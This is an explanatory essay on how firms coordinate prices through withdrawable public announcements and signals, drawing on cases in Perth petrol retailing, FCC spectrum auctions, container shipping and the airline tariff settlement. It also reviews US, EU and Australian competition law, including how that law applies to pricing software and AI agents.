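Under Fuelwatch, a state scheme that began in 2001, each petrol station in Perth files its next day's price by 2 pm, and the scheme publishes all the prices at 2.30 pm. The station must charge its filed price for 24 hours from 6 am, so it cannot test a price for just an afternoon. If BP filed a price rise on Tuesday for Wednesday, its rivals learned of it half an hour too late to change their own Wednesday prices. They could follow on Thursday at the earliest, so BP had to charge the higher price alone for at least a full day.

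Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used 15 years of Fuelwatch prices to trace how BP, the largest retailer in the city, led its rivals to a more profitable pattern. In April 2009 BP began raising prices across its network every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursday. In August Caltex switched to Friday and the other rivals followed, but BP kept to Wednesday for four more months, so its prices were 10 to 15 percent higher than theirs for two days every week. BP then moved to Friday too, and the regular cycle broke down for about three months.

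BP restored the pattern in March 2010 by skipping its Wednesday increase for one week and raising prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised their prices on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday, now at only some of its stations.

About ten weeks later, BP tested whether the others still needed a leader. It skipped Wednesday again and raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday. Caltex did the same at 33, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. BP went back to leading on Wednesday the following week, at 17 stations. When it repeated the test in 2011, Woolworths and Coles raised their prices on Thursday without prompting. BP ran three more tests in 2012 and stopped leading for good that August, more than three years after it started.

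In these tests BP stopped leading price rises, and could start again a week later if the others failed to act. Meanwhile, it reduced the cost of leading by using fewer stations. Even so, it kept 17 stations at a high price for 24 hours, which is 136 times the station-hours of Caltex's three-hour flare at one station in Sydney.

Thursday became a focal point, a choice that each firm expects the others to make. A second focal point was a price cut of exactly 2 cents on each day between increases. BP tried this from April to June 2009 and adopted it in March 2010. By April 2010, more than half the stations of each of the four largest retailers were making 2-cent cuts. With both practices in place, a one-cent rise in Thursday's price raised every other day's price that week by a cent. BP used its Wednesday stations to signal the Thursday price, and in at least 90 percent of weeks the typical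 Thursday price at each rival matched it exactly. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents a litre.

The average retail margin in Perth was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that increase was national. Byrne and de Roos estimate that Perth's margin rose 1.00 to 3.49 cents more than margins in other Australian cities, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on the period and the weeks included. This comparison could understate the effect of coordination, because retailers in the other cities also changed their pricing pattern in 2009.

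Margins continued to grow after BP stopped leading. Thursday margins rose from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015. Stations that charged a cent or two more than the typical Thursday price usually returned to the common path on Friday by cutting an extra cent or two. Every retailer could therefore propose a slightly higher price each week and take it back the next day at little cost. Stations priced a cent or two above the typical price three times as often as they priced a cent or two below it, which suggests that some of these deviations were deliberate.

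The prices were public, although only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of shoppers checked the website each day. Rivals might also have followed BP because it ran the only refinery near Perth and so knew more about costs. That would explain why they copied its price level, but not why they settled on a fixed day and a fixed daily cut. Before 2010 retailers usually raised prices when margins had almost disappeared, and afterwards they raised them every Thursday whatever the margin. Byrne and de Roos also found that wholesale costs did not predict when BP ran its tests. They cannot rule out that the retailers telephoned one another, in which case the retailers may have used the price changes to carry out an existing agreement, not to reach one.

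The 24-hour rule made each test more expensive but didn't prevent coordination. It may even have helped retailers coordinate, since retailers that can change prices only once a day have fewer of each other's price changes to interpret.

### Bids that ended in a market number

From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phones, three in each of 493 local markets. The bidders were buyers, so they gained by keeping prices low, and they proposed ways to divide the licences among themselves. Bidding stayed open on all licences until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round the FCC showed every bidder who had bid what.

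Each market had a number, and bids were in whole dollars, so a company bidding hundreds of thousands of dollars could use the last three digits to name a market at almost no cost. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between two companies, USWest and McLeod, for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had the highest bid, $287,000. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 but kept bidding on Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets and $1,059,000 on Rochester, and McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester. McLeod paid an extra $71,000 to recover its two Iowa licences.

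Such a bid was reversible only if the other company responded. If McLeod had not bid on Waterloo again, USWest could have ended up paying $313,378 for a licence it apparently didn't want. A bidder could avoid this risk by withdrawing the coded bid, because each round ended with a period for withdrawals. Its rival could then recover the licence at the old price, so the bid served only to get the rival's attention. The FCC charged a penalty for withdrawals, so this message was not entirely free. Bidders sometimes also withdrew from a licence that a rival wanted, to persuade it to stop competing elsewhere, but Cramton and Schwartz report few cases of this.

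A computer search of 23,157 bids, followed by manual checks, found 37 episodes of coded or retaliatory bidding. In 19 of them, the signalling company placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds. That rate is hard to interpret because bidders also drop out of contests for other reasons. Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two licences in each market that were open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

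The licences that companies won by signalling were not noticeably cheaper than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz reply that companies signalled where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices elsewhere too. Both points are plausible, but the main evidence that signalling affected prices is then a comparison between six bidders and everyone else, and those six may have had other things in common that helped them buy cheaply.

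The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Mercury PCS II, L.L.C* (1998) describes a clearer exchange. Mercury and a rival, High Plains, both wanted a licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). High Plains also held the highest bid in Amarillo (market 013), where Mercury had never bid. Mercury began making Lubbock bids that ended in 013 and Amarillo bids that ended in 264. High Plains stopped bidding on Lubbock, although the department said High Plains was willing to pay more, and Mercury then left the Amarillo bidding. The department called this an agreement to divide the two markets. Mercury settled before a court ruled.

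Mercury had told the FCC that the digits were only "gamesmanship", a way to show competitors what mattered to it so that they would not retaliate, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. Mercury thereby conceded that the digits were messages to rivals. Its lawyer argued more persuasively that every public bid reveals something about strategy, so every bidder would break a rule against disclosing strategy. The lawyer also said that many others had used the same digits in the same way. But unlike an ordinary bid, the last three digits of Mercury's bids were not meant as an offer to pay for the licence in question.

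### Freight increases announced weeks ahead

Like the airlines, container-shipping lines could withdraw a price increase before any customer had paid it. Between 2009 and 2015 they regularly published "general rate increases", according to the European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016). Each announcement gave the increase in dollars per standard container, the route and the starting date, which was usually three to five weeks away. After one line announced an increase, others would announce similar ones for the same route over the following days and weeks.

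In autumn 2012, for example, fourteen shipping lines announced price increases from Asia to Europe, all due to take effect on 1 November. The first two lines announced increases of $525 and $505 on 26 September. Nine more followed within a week, and by 25 October all fourteen had announced increases of between $500 and $550. Eight chose exactly $500, including the last five to announce.

The European Commission was concerned that a line could use this system to test whether rivals would support an increase, and cancel or postpone it if they didn't. Some lines did postpone or change their increases, possibly to match their rivals'. The decision doesn't say how often this happened, but many of the increases clearly didn't last. The Asia–Europe routes had seven to twelve rounds a year. Even seven increases of $500 would have added $3,500 per container each year, but rates in those years were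 generally low and often falling.

Anyone could read the announcements on the lines' websites or in the trade press. The lines said the announcements were an efficient way to inform customers, especially new ones. Supermarkets and chemical companies also announced future price rises to help customers choose the best rates, according to gCaptain's *Container Shipping Lines Offer to Settle EU Pricing Probe*.

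The European Commission doubted that customers learned much from the announcements. An announcement gave the increase but not the total price, so a new customer could not use it to compare lines. Customers also could not rely on the increase, because the line might still change it. The lines never announced a price cut, which would have been a better way to attract business. However, an existing customer knew its current rate and could use the warning to budget or ship early. The announcements may therefore have been useful to some customers while also helping the lines coordinate.

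The Commission closed the case without deciding whether the lines had broken the law or estimating how the announcements affected prices. It found no evidence of an agreement between the lines. Fourteen companies that each publish one number resemble the larger laboratory groups, whose announcements hardly raised prices, and the fall in freight rates is consistent with that result. But rates might have fallen further without the announcements. The lines could also have gained from increases that lasted only a few weeks, or from customers who bargained less hard after reading that every line planned to charge more. Weak demand was the reason for the cancellations of January 2026 and could explain many of the earlier ones too. The cancellations alone don't show whether a line expected weak demand or found that its rivals wouldn't support the increase.

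## When is a public announcement that can be withdrawn illegal?

Regulators settled or closed the airline, petrol and container-shipping cases, so no court decided whether a seller may announce a price rise and take it back if rivals don't follow. American law makes such a case hard to win. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers price fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp points out that all three require an agreement between independent parties, and a seller can make an announcement alone.

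If seller A announces $12 and seller B then charges $12 too, neither has promised the other anything. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal by itself. To prove a conspiracy, a plaintiff needs further evidence, called a plus factor, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

### How the government found an agreement among the airlines

Both of the U.S. Department of Justice's claims dealt with this problem. In the first, the department treated the airlines' filings as one long negotiation. Announcing a single future fare would have been unilateral, but the replies to it looked like bargaining. The department also alleged that airlines had sometimes acted against their own independent interests, which is a typical plus factor.

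That argument works only if the exchange is long. If one airline had filed an increase and the others had matched it the next day, the department would have had little evidence that they were accepting a proposal rather than making an ordinary decision to follow.

For the second claim, the department could treat the shared system itself as the airlines' agreement, because they owned the database company together and some of them sat on its board. The claim therefore did not depend on any bargain over fares. This kind of agreement is easier to prove, but it exists only where rivals share a system, not where two sellers post prices on their own websites.

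### The Ethyl case

A decade earlier, the FTC had tried to condemn advance notice without finding any agreement. It relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". Congress left the phrase undefined because it expected businesses to invent practices that it could not list in advance.

In May 1979 the FTC brought a complaint under Section 5 against the four American makers of lead antiknock compounds. Du Pont and Ethyl had about 72 percent of the market in 1974, and PPG and Nalco had the rest. The complaint covered four practices: 30 days' notice of price changes, press announcements of those changes, most-favoured-customer clauses, and uniform prices that included delivery. The FTC argued that these practices helped keep prices high by making rivals' prices easier to predict. It did not allege that the companies had agreed to use any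 of the practices.

An administrative judge ruled against the companies in 1981 and banned advance notice of price increases. In March 1983 the commissioners narrowed that ruling by three votes to one. They allowed the 30-day clauses and the press announcements, but held that Ethyl and Du Pont had broken the law by using most-favoured-customer clauses and by regularly giving customers a few days more notice than the 30 days their contracts required. They also found all four companies liable for uniform delivered pricing. Pertschuk (1983), in *Opinion of the Commission*, explained that high parallel prices would not be illegal by themselves, and that the FTC had to identify a specific practice that promoted them.

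A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1984. The judges accepted that Section 5 covers more than the Sherman Act, but the majority wanted a limit so that companies could tell in advance what was legal. If rivals have no agreement, even a tacit one, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct. It could do this with evidence that a company meant to restrain competition or had no independent, legitimate reason for what it did.

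The antiknock makers had such reasons. Ethyl introduced the practices before 1948, when it was the only producer and so had no rival to coordinate with. Advance notice helped refiners plan their purchases and budgets. The most-favoured-customer clause assured small refiners that larger ones such as Gulf would not get a better price.

The court also found too little evidence that the practices had reduced competition. Nalco gave discounts on more than 80 percent of its sales, and PPG on 58 percent by 1979. Twenty of the 24 list-price increases between 1974 and 1979 followed public announcements that raw lead had become more expensive. Ethyl and Du Pont earned far more than was usual in the chemical industry, but the court attributed this to the market, which was shrinking, had few sellers, and served customers who would buy about as much at a higher price.

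The court's reasoning about the extra days of notice is persuasive. The FTC had banned a few extra days that added little, but it still allowed 30 days' notice. A company could propose an increase at little risk because it could cancel, change or postpone it during that month. Rivals usually heard about the increase within hours anyway, because buyers rang them to ask for a better price. In August 1977, Du Pont gave only 30 days' notice. Ethyl then announced a smaller increase, and Du Pont came down to Ethyl's figure before its own increase took effect. In Holt and Scheffman's account, the extra days let rivals match an increase for the same date, but a leader that could postpone its increase could wait for them without the extra days.

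One of the three judges agreed that the evidence was too weak but objected to the new limit on Section 5. That judge thought Section 5 might suit practices that are hard to define, because it only lets the FTC order a company to change its future conduct. A company that misjudges what is legal under Section 5 faces no criminal penalty or triple damages.

### Invitations that nobody accepts

American authorities have had more success against sellers that put a proposal into words. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff and proposed that both raise fares by 20 percent. Braniff did not agree, so there was no conspiracy, but an appeals court ruled that the offer could count as attempted monopolisation. This charge is available only if the two companies together would dominate a market.

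Since the early 1990s the FTC has used Section 5 instead. Crowell & Moring's *Solicitations to Collude Are the Worst Type of Invitation* explains that the FTC considers an invitation illegal even if the rival ignores it. The early cases mostly involved private conversations. Valassis made its offer in public, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) gives the agency's reasons for acting without proof of acceptance. It can be difficult to tell whether a rival has accepted, and a rival learns what the proposer wants even if it rejects the proposal. The FTC also saw no legitimate purpose that banning such invitations would endanger.

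Valassis's offer was unusually detailed. The company would quote News America's customers $6.00 a page, well above the going price, and would honour four outstanding bids to those customers for only ten more days. It would then look for "concrete evidence" that News America was doing the same. Stock analysts didn't need these details. The FTC added that News America may have found the offer more believable because it was public, since securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. A false offer could therefore have got Valassis into legal trouble.

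The FTC did not challenge Valassis's failed price increase of 2001. The increase probably conveyed much the same wish, but it was a price that customers could and did pay.

The FTC's 2010 case against the truck-rental company U-Haul involved both words and prices. According to Mondaq (2010), U-Haul raised its rates and used employees and franchisees to encourage its rival Budget to do the same. If Budget refused, U-Haul cut its rates below Budget's and told Budget so. The FTC also alleged that U-Haul used an earnings call to signal that it would keep its rates up as long as Budget stayed within 3 to 5 percent of them. U-Haul had made a reversible proposal with an explicit threat, but the FTC's case relied on the messages that came with the price changes. U-Haul and Valassis both settled, so neither case led to a court ruling on how far Section 5 applies to public statements.

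### Concerted practices in Europe and Australia

European Union law forbids anticompetitive agreements and also concerted practices, in which rivals coordinate without reaching an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm may adapt to what its rivals do or to what it expects them to do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans, if the aim or result is to distort normal competition. The contact is a concerted practice only if it also affects what the firms then do in the market, but the law presumes that a firm uses what it learns from a rival unless the firm publicly objects or reports the contact.

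Public announcements once seemed fairly safe legally. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wood-pulp producers had not broken the law merely by announcing their prices to customers every quarter. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) describes the container-shipping investigation as a significant departure from that ruling. But the investigation ended without a ruling. Neale McDonald, a competition lawyer, told Out-Law News that a formal decision might have made the law clearer to companies.

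The European Commission's 2023 guidelines offer some of that guidance. They distinguish a decision to change prices on a date in the near future from talk about future prices that doesn't commit the seller. Such talk generally doesn't help customers, and it may reveal the seller's plans to rivals.

One of its examples comes close to describing reversible proposals. Four suppliers with 70 percent of a market post their future prices several months ahead and often revise them before customers can place orders. Their executives also comment publicly on how rivals should change their prices. The Commission considers this likely to be a restriction "by object", so a regulator would not have to prove any effect on prices. Because the example includes the executives' comments, it is unclear whether frequent revisions alone would be enough.

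In another example, a chief executive says on an earnings call that the industry needs a price rise and promises to follow any increase that competitors announce. The Commission calls this an invitation to collude, but treats it as a possible breach only if rivals' statements or behaviour show that they took the invitation into account. An invitation that every rival ignores could therefore violate Section 5 in the United States without being a concerted practice in Europe.

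Prices that customers can already pay are harder to challenge. The Commission cites petrol-station price signs as a typical example of public information that helps consumers, provided there is no collusion behind it. A Sydney station that raised its price for three hours was also showing drivers a real price. None of the Commission's examples covers a seller that briefly changes a real price to send a message.

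In June 2012 Australia introduced a law specifically against price signalling. It banned private disclosures of prices to competitors outside the ordinary course of business. It also banned any disclosure of prices or business strategy, even a public one, made for the purpose of substantially lessening competition. The second ban required no agreement and no response from a rival. But the government applied the law only to banking, so the ACCC could not use it against the petrol retailers in 2014. In 2017 Parliament replaced it with a ban, covering every industry, on concerted practices that substantially lessen competition. A firm can engage in a concerted practice only with somebody else, so a one-sided announcement that would have broken the old law may now be legal.

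### When software makes the announcement

A company cannot avoid liability by saying that its software set the price. The European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant who works under the firm's direction or control. If A's agent posts a proposal, the law treats the proposal as A's.

It is less clear when B has received A's offer. A European court has held that sending a message to a firm does not by itself prove that the firm knew its contents, and the firm may show that nobody looked at it. If only B's software read the offer, B's managers could truthfully say they never saw it. The comparison with an employee suggests that B should still be responsible, but the Commission does not discuss this situation.

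The requirement of an agreement is a bigger obstacle. Most of the recent American cases involve sellers that use the same software. RealPage sold large landlords a program that recommended rents. In Hovenkamp's view, the landlords crossed the line into price fixing because they supplied confidential data and agreed to charge the recommended rents. The Justice Department obtained a consent decree against RealPage, and in July 2026 it negotiated another with Willow Bridge, a property manager that used the software. The second decree also restricts landlords from exchanging competitively relevant pricing information.

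In 2025, however, a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels that bought the same pricing software. The hotels could reject its recommendations, though they usually accepted them. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong and expects a recent amendment to California's antitrust law would lead to a different result. But the part of the amendment that Hovenkamp quotes applies to coercing a seller into adopting a recommended price, and hotels that were free to refuse do not seem to have been coerced.

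None of these decisions, decrees or laws addresses a public offer that a seller or its agent makes and then withdraws. They concern sellers that share programs or exchange private data, and two sellers whose separate agents watch each other's public prices do neither. The law firm VBB (2023) reads the European guidelines as allowing a company, in principle, to use its own pricing tool with public data, but considers the law uncertain if such tools become able to develop coordination strategies themselves. Hovenkamp writes that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. By that test, two owners who each told an agent to maximise profit would have agreed to nothing, even if their agents then coordinated.

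Section 5 might apply to such agents because it does not require an agreement. The test from the Ethyl case may be easier to meet when software sets prices. A month's notice helps customers plan, but a price withdrawn after one minute helps almost nobody, so a company might struggle to give a legitimate reason for it. The company could say it was testing demand, which would be more believable if the agent measured sales as well as rivals' reactions.

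An agent's instructions might be evidence of intent. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) argue that companies should disclose the prompts they give to language models that set prices. But they expect those prompts to contain ordinary business phrases such as "maximize revenue". If so, disclosure would often reveal no intention to collude.

Section 5 does not apply to airlines, but the Department of Transportation has a similar power over unfair competition in that industry. Modi's *Reaching Colluding Altitude* proposes using that power against pricing algorithms. Members of Congress have introduced bills on algorithmic pricing, including one in 2024, but these have made little progress.

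### Would a wider ban stop useful notice?

The main argument for a wider ban is that rivals can follow a proposal without replying to it. BP's rivals in Perth only had to copy its price. A law that requires proof of an agreement may not cover the proposals that work most smoothly, and a ban on invitations does not cover those that a seller makes through prices alone. AI agents that can make many attempts an hour would make both gaps more important.

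The opposing argument is that buyers and investors need to know what companies plan to do. Refiners wanted notice of antiknock prices, and shareholders have reason to ask about strategy. VBB's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) warns that the European approach could catch legitimate statements to investors because it considers only whether an announcement benefits consumers. That description is somewhat too narrow, since the European Commission also considers the market and what rivals can learn from the statement. But a cautious company might still say less than the law allows. The Federal Trade Commission recognised this risk in the Valassis case, and its order lets the company publish anything that securities law requires.

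This objection is much stronger against a ban on all notice than against a ban on only the notice that buyers can't rely on. The airline settlement with United and USAir shows how a regulator might separate the two. It prohibited first ticket dates, but the U.S. Department of Justice still allowed the airlines to say in general terms that rising costs would push up fares, because it thought such statements were too vague to help airlines coordinate. The airlines could also advertise the last day of a new promotional fare and guarantee a fare when a passenger made a reservation.

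The settlement also barred airlines from filing a more expensive copy of an existing fare, waiting for rivals to do the same, and then withdrawing the cheaper one. The expensive copy was technically on sale, but no sensible traveller would buy it while the cheaper fare remained, so its only use was as a message. A seller that raises its only price for an hour is harder to catch with such a rule, because a few customers may pay the higher price.

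Banning withdrawals altogether would have drawbacks, because customers benefit when a seller cancels a price increase it no longer needs. Under a ban, some sellers would go through with the increase and others would stop announcing increases in advance. A rule against repeated proposals that are of no use to buyers would do less harm, although each seller could still make its first few attempts without much risk.

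## What happened when regulators restricted these announcements?

The airlines stopped announcing future fares under two nearly identical court orders, one for United and USAir and one for the other six airlines and ATP. The second order became final in August 1994 and ran for ten years. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994) contains its text and the government's explanation of each clause. Each airline could still set its own fares and react to its rivals' fares, but lost most of the tools for negotiating with them before anyone bought a ticket.

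| An airline may not | What it could otherwise do | What the clause removes |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with another airline on any fare | Fix prices by any method | Nothing new, but a breach is now also contempt of court |
| Publish a first ticket date | Propose an increase weeks before charging it | Proposals without exposure |
| Publish a last ticket date, with some exceptions | Offer to end a discount if a rival ends its own | Cheap, conditional threats |
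| Show rivals its tags or similar labels | Mark fares in many markets as one package | Links between markets |
| File a fare only to communicate a plan | Post a dearer copy of a fare that is still on sale | Offers that no customer would accept |
| Use several footnote labels for the same information, or label an empty footnote | Draw a rival's attention to particular fares | Hidden emphasis |
| Put messages in fare codes | Include a rival's initials in the code | A way to address one rival |

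The ban on first ticket dates had no exceptions. Last ticket dates can help customers, so an airline could still announce when a sale would end if it advertised the sale to a meaningful number of likely buyers. It could also copy another airline's sale fare, including the end date, on the same route or between airports within 100 miles of that route's endpoints. It could extend such a date once without advertising. The airline had to keep a copy of each advertisement, or a record of the fare it was matching, for three years. These conditions made the dates more expensive to use as messages and gave the government records to check.

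ATP also could not send fare changes to the airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems, or more often than at least one of those systems updated its own fares. Without this rule, airlines could have exchanged several rounds of fares in a day that were nominally on sale but that no travel agent could yet see.

Michael London's objection that travellers would lose useful notice did not change the order. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out how unreliable the notices were and added that airlines could still publish different fares for different travel dates, as long as people could buy them now. This answers the objection for travellers looking for a cheap week to fly, but those deciding whether to wait for next week's sale did lose advance notice of it.

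### Increases that lasted a weekend

Before signing, American obtained clarification about fare increases that were briefly on sale. Its lawyer described a series of examples in a letter of 21 January 1994, and the Department of Justice confirmed that the order allowed all of them.

In the simplest example, an airline files an increase at noon on Friday and starts selling at the higher fare that evening or the next morning. On Sunday it sees that some rivals have not matched, and withdraws the increase. In another example, airline A raises fares by 10 percent on Friday, airline B raises the same fares by 5 percent on Saturday, and both withdraw their increases on Sunday. The next Friday A raises its fares by 5 percent, B matches on Saturday, and the increase stays. The airlines have made an offer, a counteroffer and an acceptance in eight days. The order allowed this even if airlines did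 it regularly.

The department reasoned that the higher fares were genuine offers to customers because the airline risked losing sales for at least 24 hours. It conceded that the fares might have "an element of communication inherent" in them. The order therefore still allowed reversible proposals but raised their exposure time from zero to about a day.

A day is a weak deterrent, since seller A in the earlier illustration would risk one for about a 4 percent chance of a month at $12. Airlines could lose even less by raising fares on a weekend, when business travellers presumably bought fewer tickets. Delta's failed increase of August 2012 was a similar attempt, though it began on a Monday.

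The letter also allowed airlines to retaliate on other routes. If airline A offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to B, B may match it there, offer $101 on a route that matters to A, and withdraw both fares a day later. American had pressured Delta this way in 1989. Under the order, airlines could do this only without special labels or expiry dates, but using the same unusual price, like $101, on both routes helps show that the fares are linked, as a label would.

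### Fares after the settlement

In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared airline markets that the case was more likely to affect with those it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

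A surge in demand is an unlikely explanation because it would normally have raised ticket sales as well as prices, and sales declined. Higher fuel prices are also unlikely to be the cause, since they should have raised fares in both groups of markets. Miller found a similar decline and recovery in the importance of multimarket contact, meaning how much airlines' behaviour depends on meeting the same rivals on many routes. That is what one would expect if airlines could again reward or punish a rival on one route for what it did on another, which the January letter had expressly permitted.

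The timing suggests that uncertainty restrained the airlines more than the order did. During the investigation, they did not know which practices the government would challenge, and American complained about this. Afterwards, they had a written list of practices the government would not challenge. But the evidence can be read in other ways. Miller's comparison measures the effect of the whole case and cannot isolate the ban on first ticket dates. Fares might have risen further if the airlines had kept using those dates.

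### American's travel dates

On 6 August 2004, four days before the order was due to expire, the government asked a court to find American in contempt of it. The Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* describes an unusual fare increase. American left the price alone but required passengers to book four days earlier, which forces some late bookers to buy a more expensive ticket. The new rule applied only to trips starting after a future date unrelated to any season, special event or new service.

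Because of the future travel date, American risked losing only passengers booking later trips; those flying sooner could still buy tickets under the old rule. When other airlines did not follow, American filed low fares at their hubs. Some of these fares carried the same travel dates as the stricter ones, which linked the threat to the proposal much as footnote designators had.

The government had foreseen this in 1994, when it wrote that the order would stop airlines from using travel dates to coordinate. But under the order, publishing travel dates was not a violation in itself, because travellers need them. The petition also included a separate complaint that American had introduced cheaper fares without cancelling more expensive ones with the same rules and available seats.

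American settled the same day without admitting anything. It agreed to pay $3 million, including the cost of the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004). For seven years, it could not use travel dates to start or match a fare increase, or to start or extend retaliation on another route. The department's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) still let it use travel dates for holidays, seasons, special events and changes in service.

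The 1994 ban on fares filed "solely to communicate" required the government to show what an airline intended. The 2004 order improved on this by defining a fare increase as a change that American should reasonably know would lose it ticket sales unless other airlines matched. The government can estimate that likely effect from sales data. However, the 2004 order bound only American, and the restrictions on the other five airlines and ATP ended that August.

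### The petrol retailers' settlements

Australia's competition regulator tried a different approach with Informed Sources, the petrol retailers' price-sharing service, by changing who could see the prices. It did not restrict how often a retailer could change its prices or how soon it could withdraw an increase.

In March 2014, a senator asked about making the data public. The regulator replied that publication would not address its concerns, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2014). Retailers could signal their intentions to one another and watch the response just as well if drivers could also see the data.

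In December 2015, two months before the trial was due, the ACCC nevertheless settled with Informed Sources, BP, Caltex, Woolworths and 7-Eleven, mainly on the condition that the prices be published. For five years, Informed Sources would let consumers see the prices free at the same time as the retailers, and sell the data to other companies on reasonable terms. The regulator's chairman now said that transparency would reduce the potential for harm. Coles Express had settled a few days earlier, promising to leave the service when its contract ended in April 2016 and not to join a similar one for five years. Mobil had made a comparable promise in 2014. The ACCC dropped the case, in which it had sought financial penalties.

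The two positions on publication can be reconciled. Publication still lets rivals see a proposed price increase, but it can also cost the first stations to raise prices more in lost sales, provided that drivers use the data to avoid them.

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found almost no change in the apps available to drivers in Melbourne. A free app called PetrolSpy already collected prices from its users, and not many drivers had adopted it. Several state governments were also introducing price websites, which left little reason to build a business on bought data, although Victoria, where Melbourne is, had not introduced one.

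Excluding Coles did not work as planned either. Informed Sources sent people to record Coles's prices by hand, and by July 2016 it was covering 111 of Coles's 147 Melbourne stations once a day. Rivals could therefore still see prices at most Coles stations there, even though Coles could no longer see theirs.

### How not knowing helped Coles charge more

Byrne and colleagues compared daily prices at 682 Melbourne stations before and after Coles left. Coles's margin over the wholesale price rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its four large rivals' margins rose by 3.4 cents, both increases of roughly half. The researchers estimate that the settlement raised the retailers' profits by 33 million Australian dollars a year.

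They explain this with a model of two petrol stations at opposite ends of a road, like the two shops in the earlier example. Suppose each litre costs a station 110 cents, a driver would pay 10 cents a litre more to avoid driving the whole length of the road, and drivers buy 100 litres in total. If both stations set their prices at the same time, each charges 120 cents, sells 50 litres and earns $5.00.

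Now suppose station 1 sets its price first and can't change it, and station 2 sees that price before choosing its own. Station 2's best price is

*p*₂ = (*p*₁ + 10 + 110) / 2,

so it charges half a cent more for every cent that station 1 adds. Station 1 can therefore raise its price without losing as many customers as it otherwise would. It does best at 125 cents, and station 2 then charges 122.5. Station 1 sells 37.5 litres and earns $5.63. Station 2 sells 62.5 litres and earns $7.81.

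Station 1 could not hold this price if it could see its rival's price and react to it. If the rival charged 122.5 cents, Station 1 would want to cut its own price to 121.25, the rival would respond, and both prices would fall back to 120. A station that can't see its rival's price has no reason to make that first cut. Because Coles couldn't see its rivals' prices, it acted as if it had promised to leave its own price alone, and rivals could undercut it slightly without starting a price war.

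The percentage changes in this model are the same whatever the costs, so they can be set beside the Melbourne estimates:

| | Coles in Melbourne | Station 1 in the model | Coles's rivals in Melbourne | Station 2 in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market share** | Down 33% | Down 25% | Up 45% on average | Up 25% |
| **Profit** | Up 4% | Up 12.5% | Up 38% to 77% | Up 56% |

The model fits well for a simple one. The sizes of the price changes also match it fairly well, with station 1 raising its price by twice as much as station 2 in the model. Oil prices and the number of stations were stable in these years, and the changes appeared soon after Coles left. However, the study is mainly a before-and-after comparison, with no city unaffected by the settlement to serve as a control. Two of the five researchers had worked for the regulator on the case, so they had no obvious reason to want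 its settlement to look bad.

A retailer may profit from leaving the service, but it would rather somebody else left, because the retailer that stays gains more. This could explain why no retailer had left earlier. In the example, leaving earns station 1 an extra 63 cents and its rival an extra $2.81.

This result is about how hard retailers undercut one another between price increases. The regulator had been trying to stop them from raising prices together, so the result doesn't mean that the shared data had been harmless.

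### Would removing two retailers have worked?

The joint increases continued after Coles left. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, which models the point when petrol is cheap and every retailer wants prices to rise, but none wants to raise them first.

In an invented example, each retailer earns $100 a day while all prices are low and $200 once all are high. When only some retailers have raised their prices, each of them earns $60 and each of the others earns $120. If all but one have raised their prices, the last does so at once because its earnings will rise from $120 to $200. The second-last retailer knows this, so it also raises its price at once, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The first retailer therefore earns $60 only until the others react. Byrne and colleagues compare this to falling dominoes.

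Price changes can still spread from one retailer to the next when one of them can't see the others' prices, because that retailer can go first. Coles could lead its rivals as long as it knew they would see its prices, which people were recording by hand.

Two retailers that can't see each other are a bigger obstacle. If one raises its price, the other won't notice, and the increase stays incomplete. In a simplified version, both must decide at the outset whether to raise their prices, and each thinks the other equally likely to do either. Raising earns $200 if the other also raises and $60 if it doesn't, an average of $130. Not raising earns $120 or $100, an average of $110, so both raise. But if a retailer alone at the high price earned nothing, raising would average only $100, and neither would raise. In the full model, too, removing two retailers prevents the increase only if raising first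 is costly enough.

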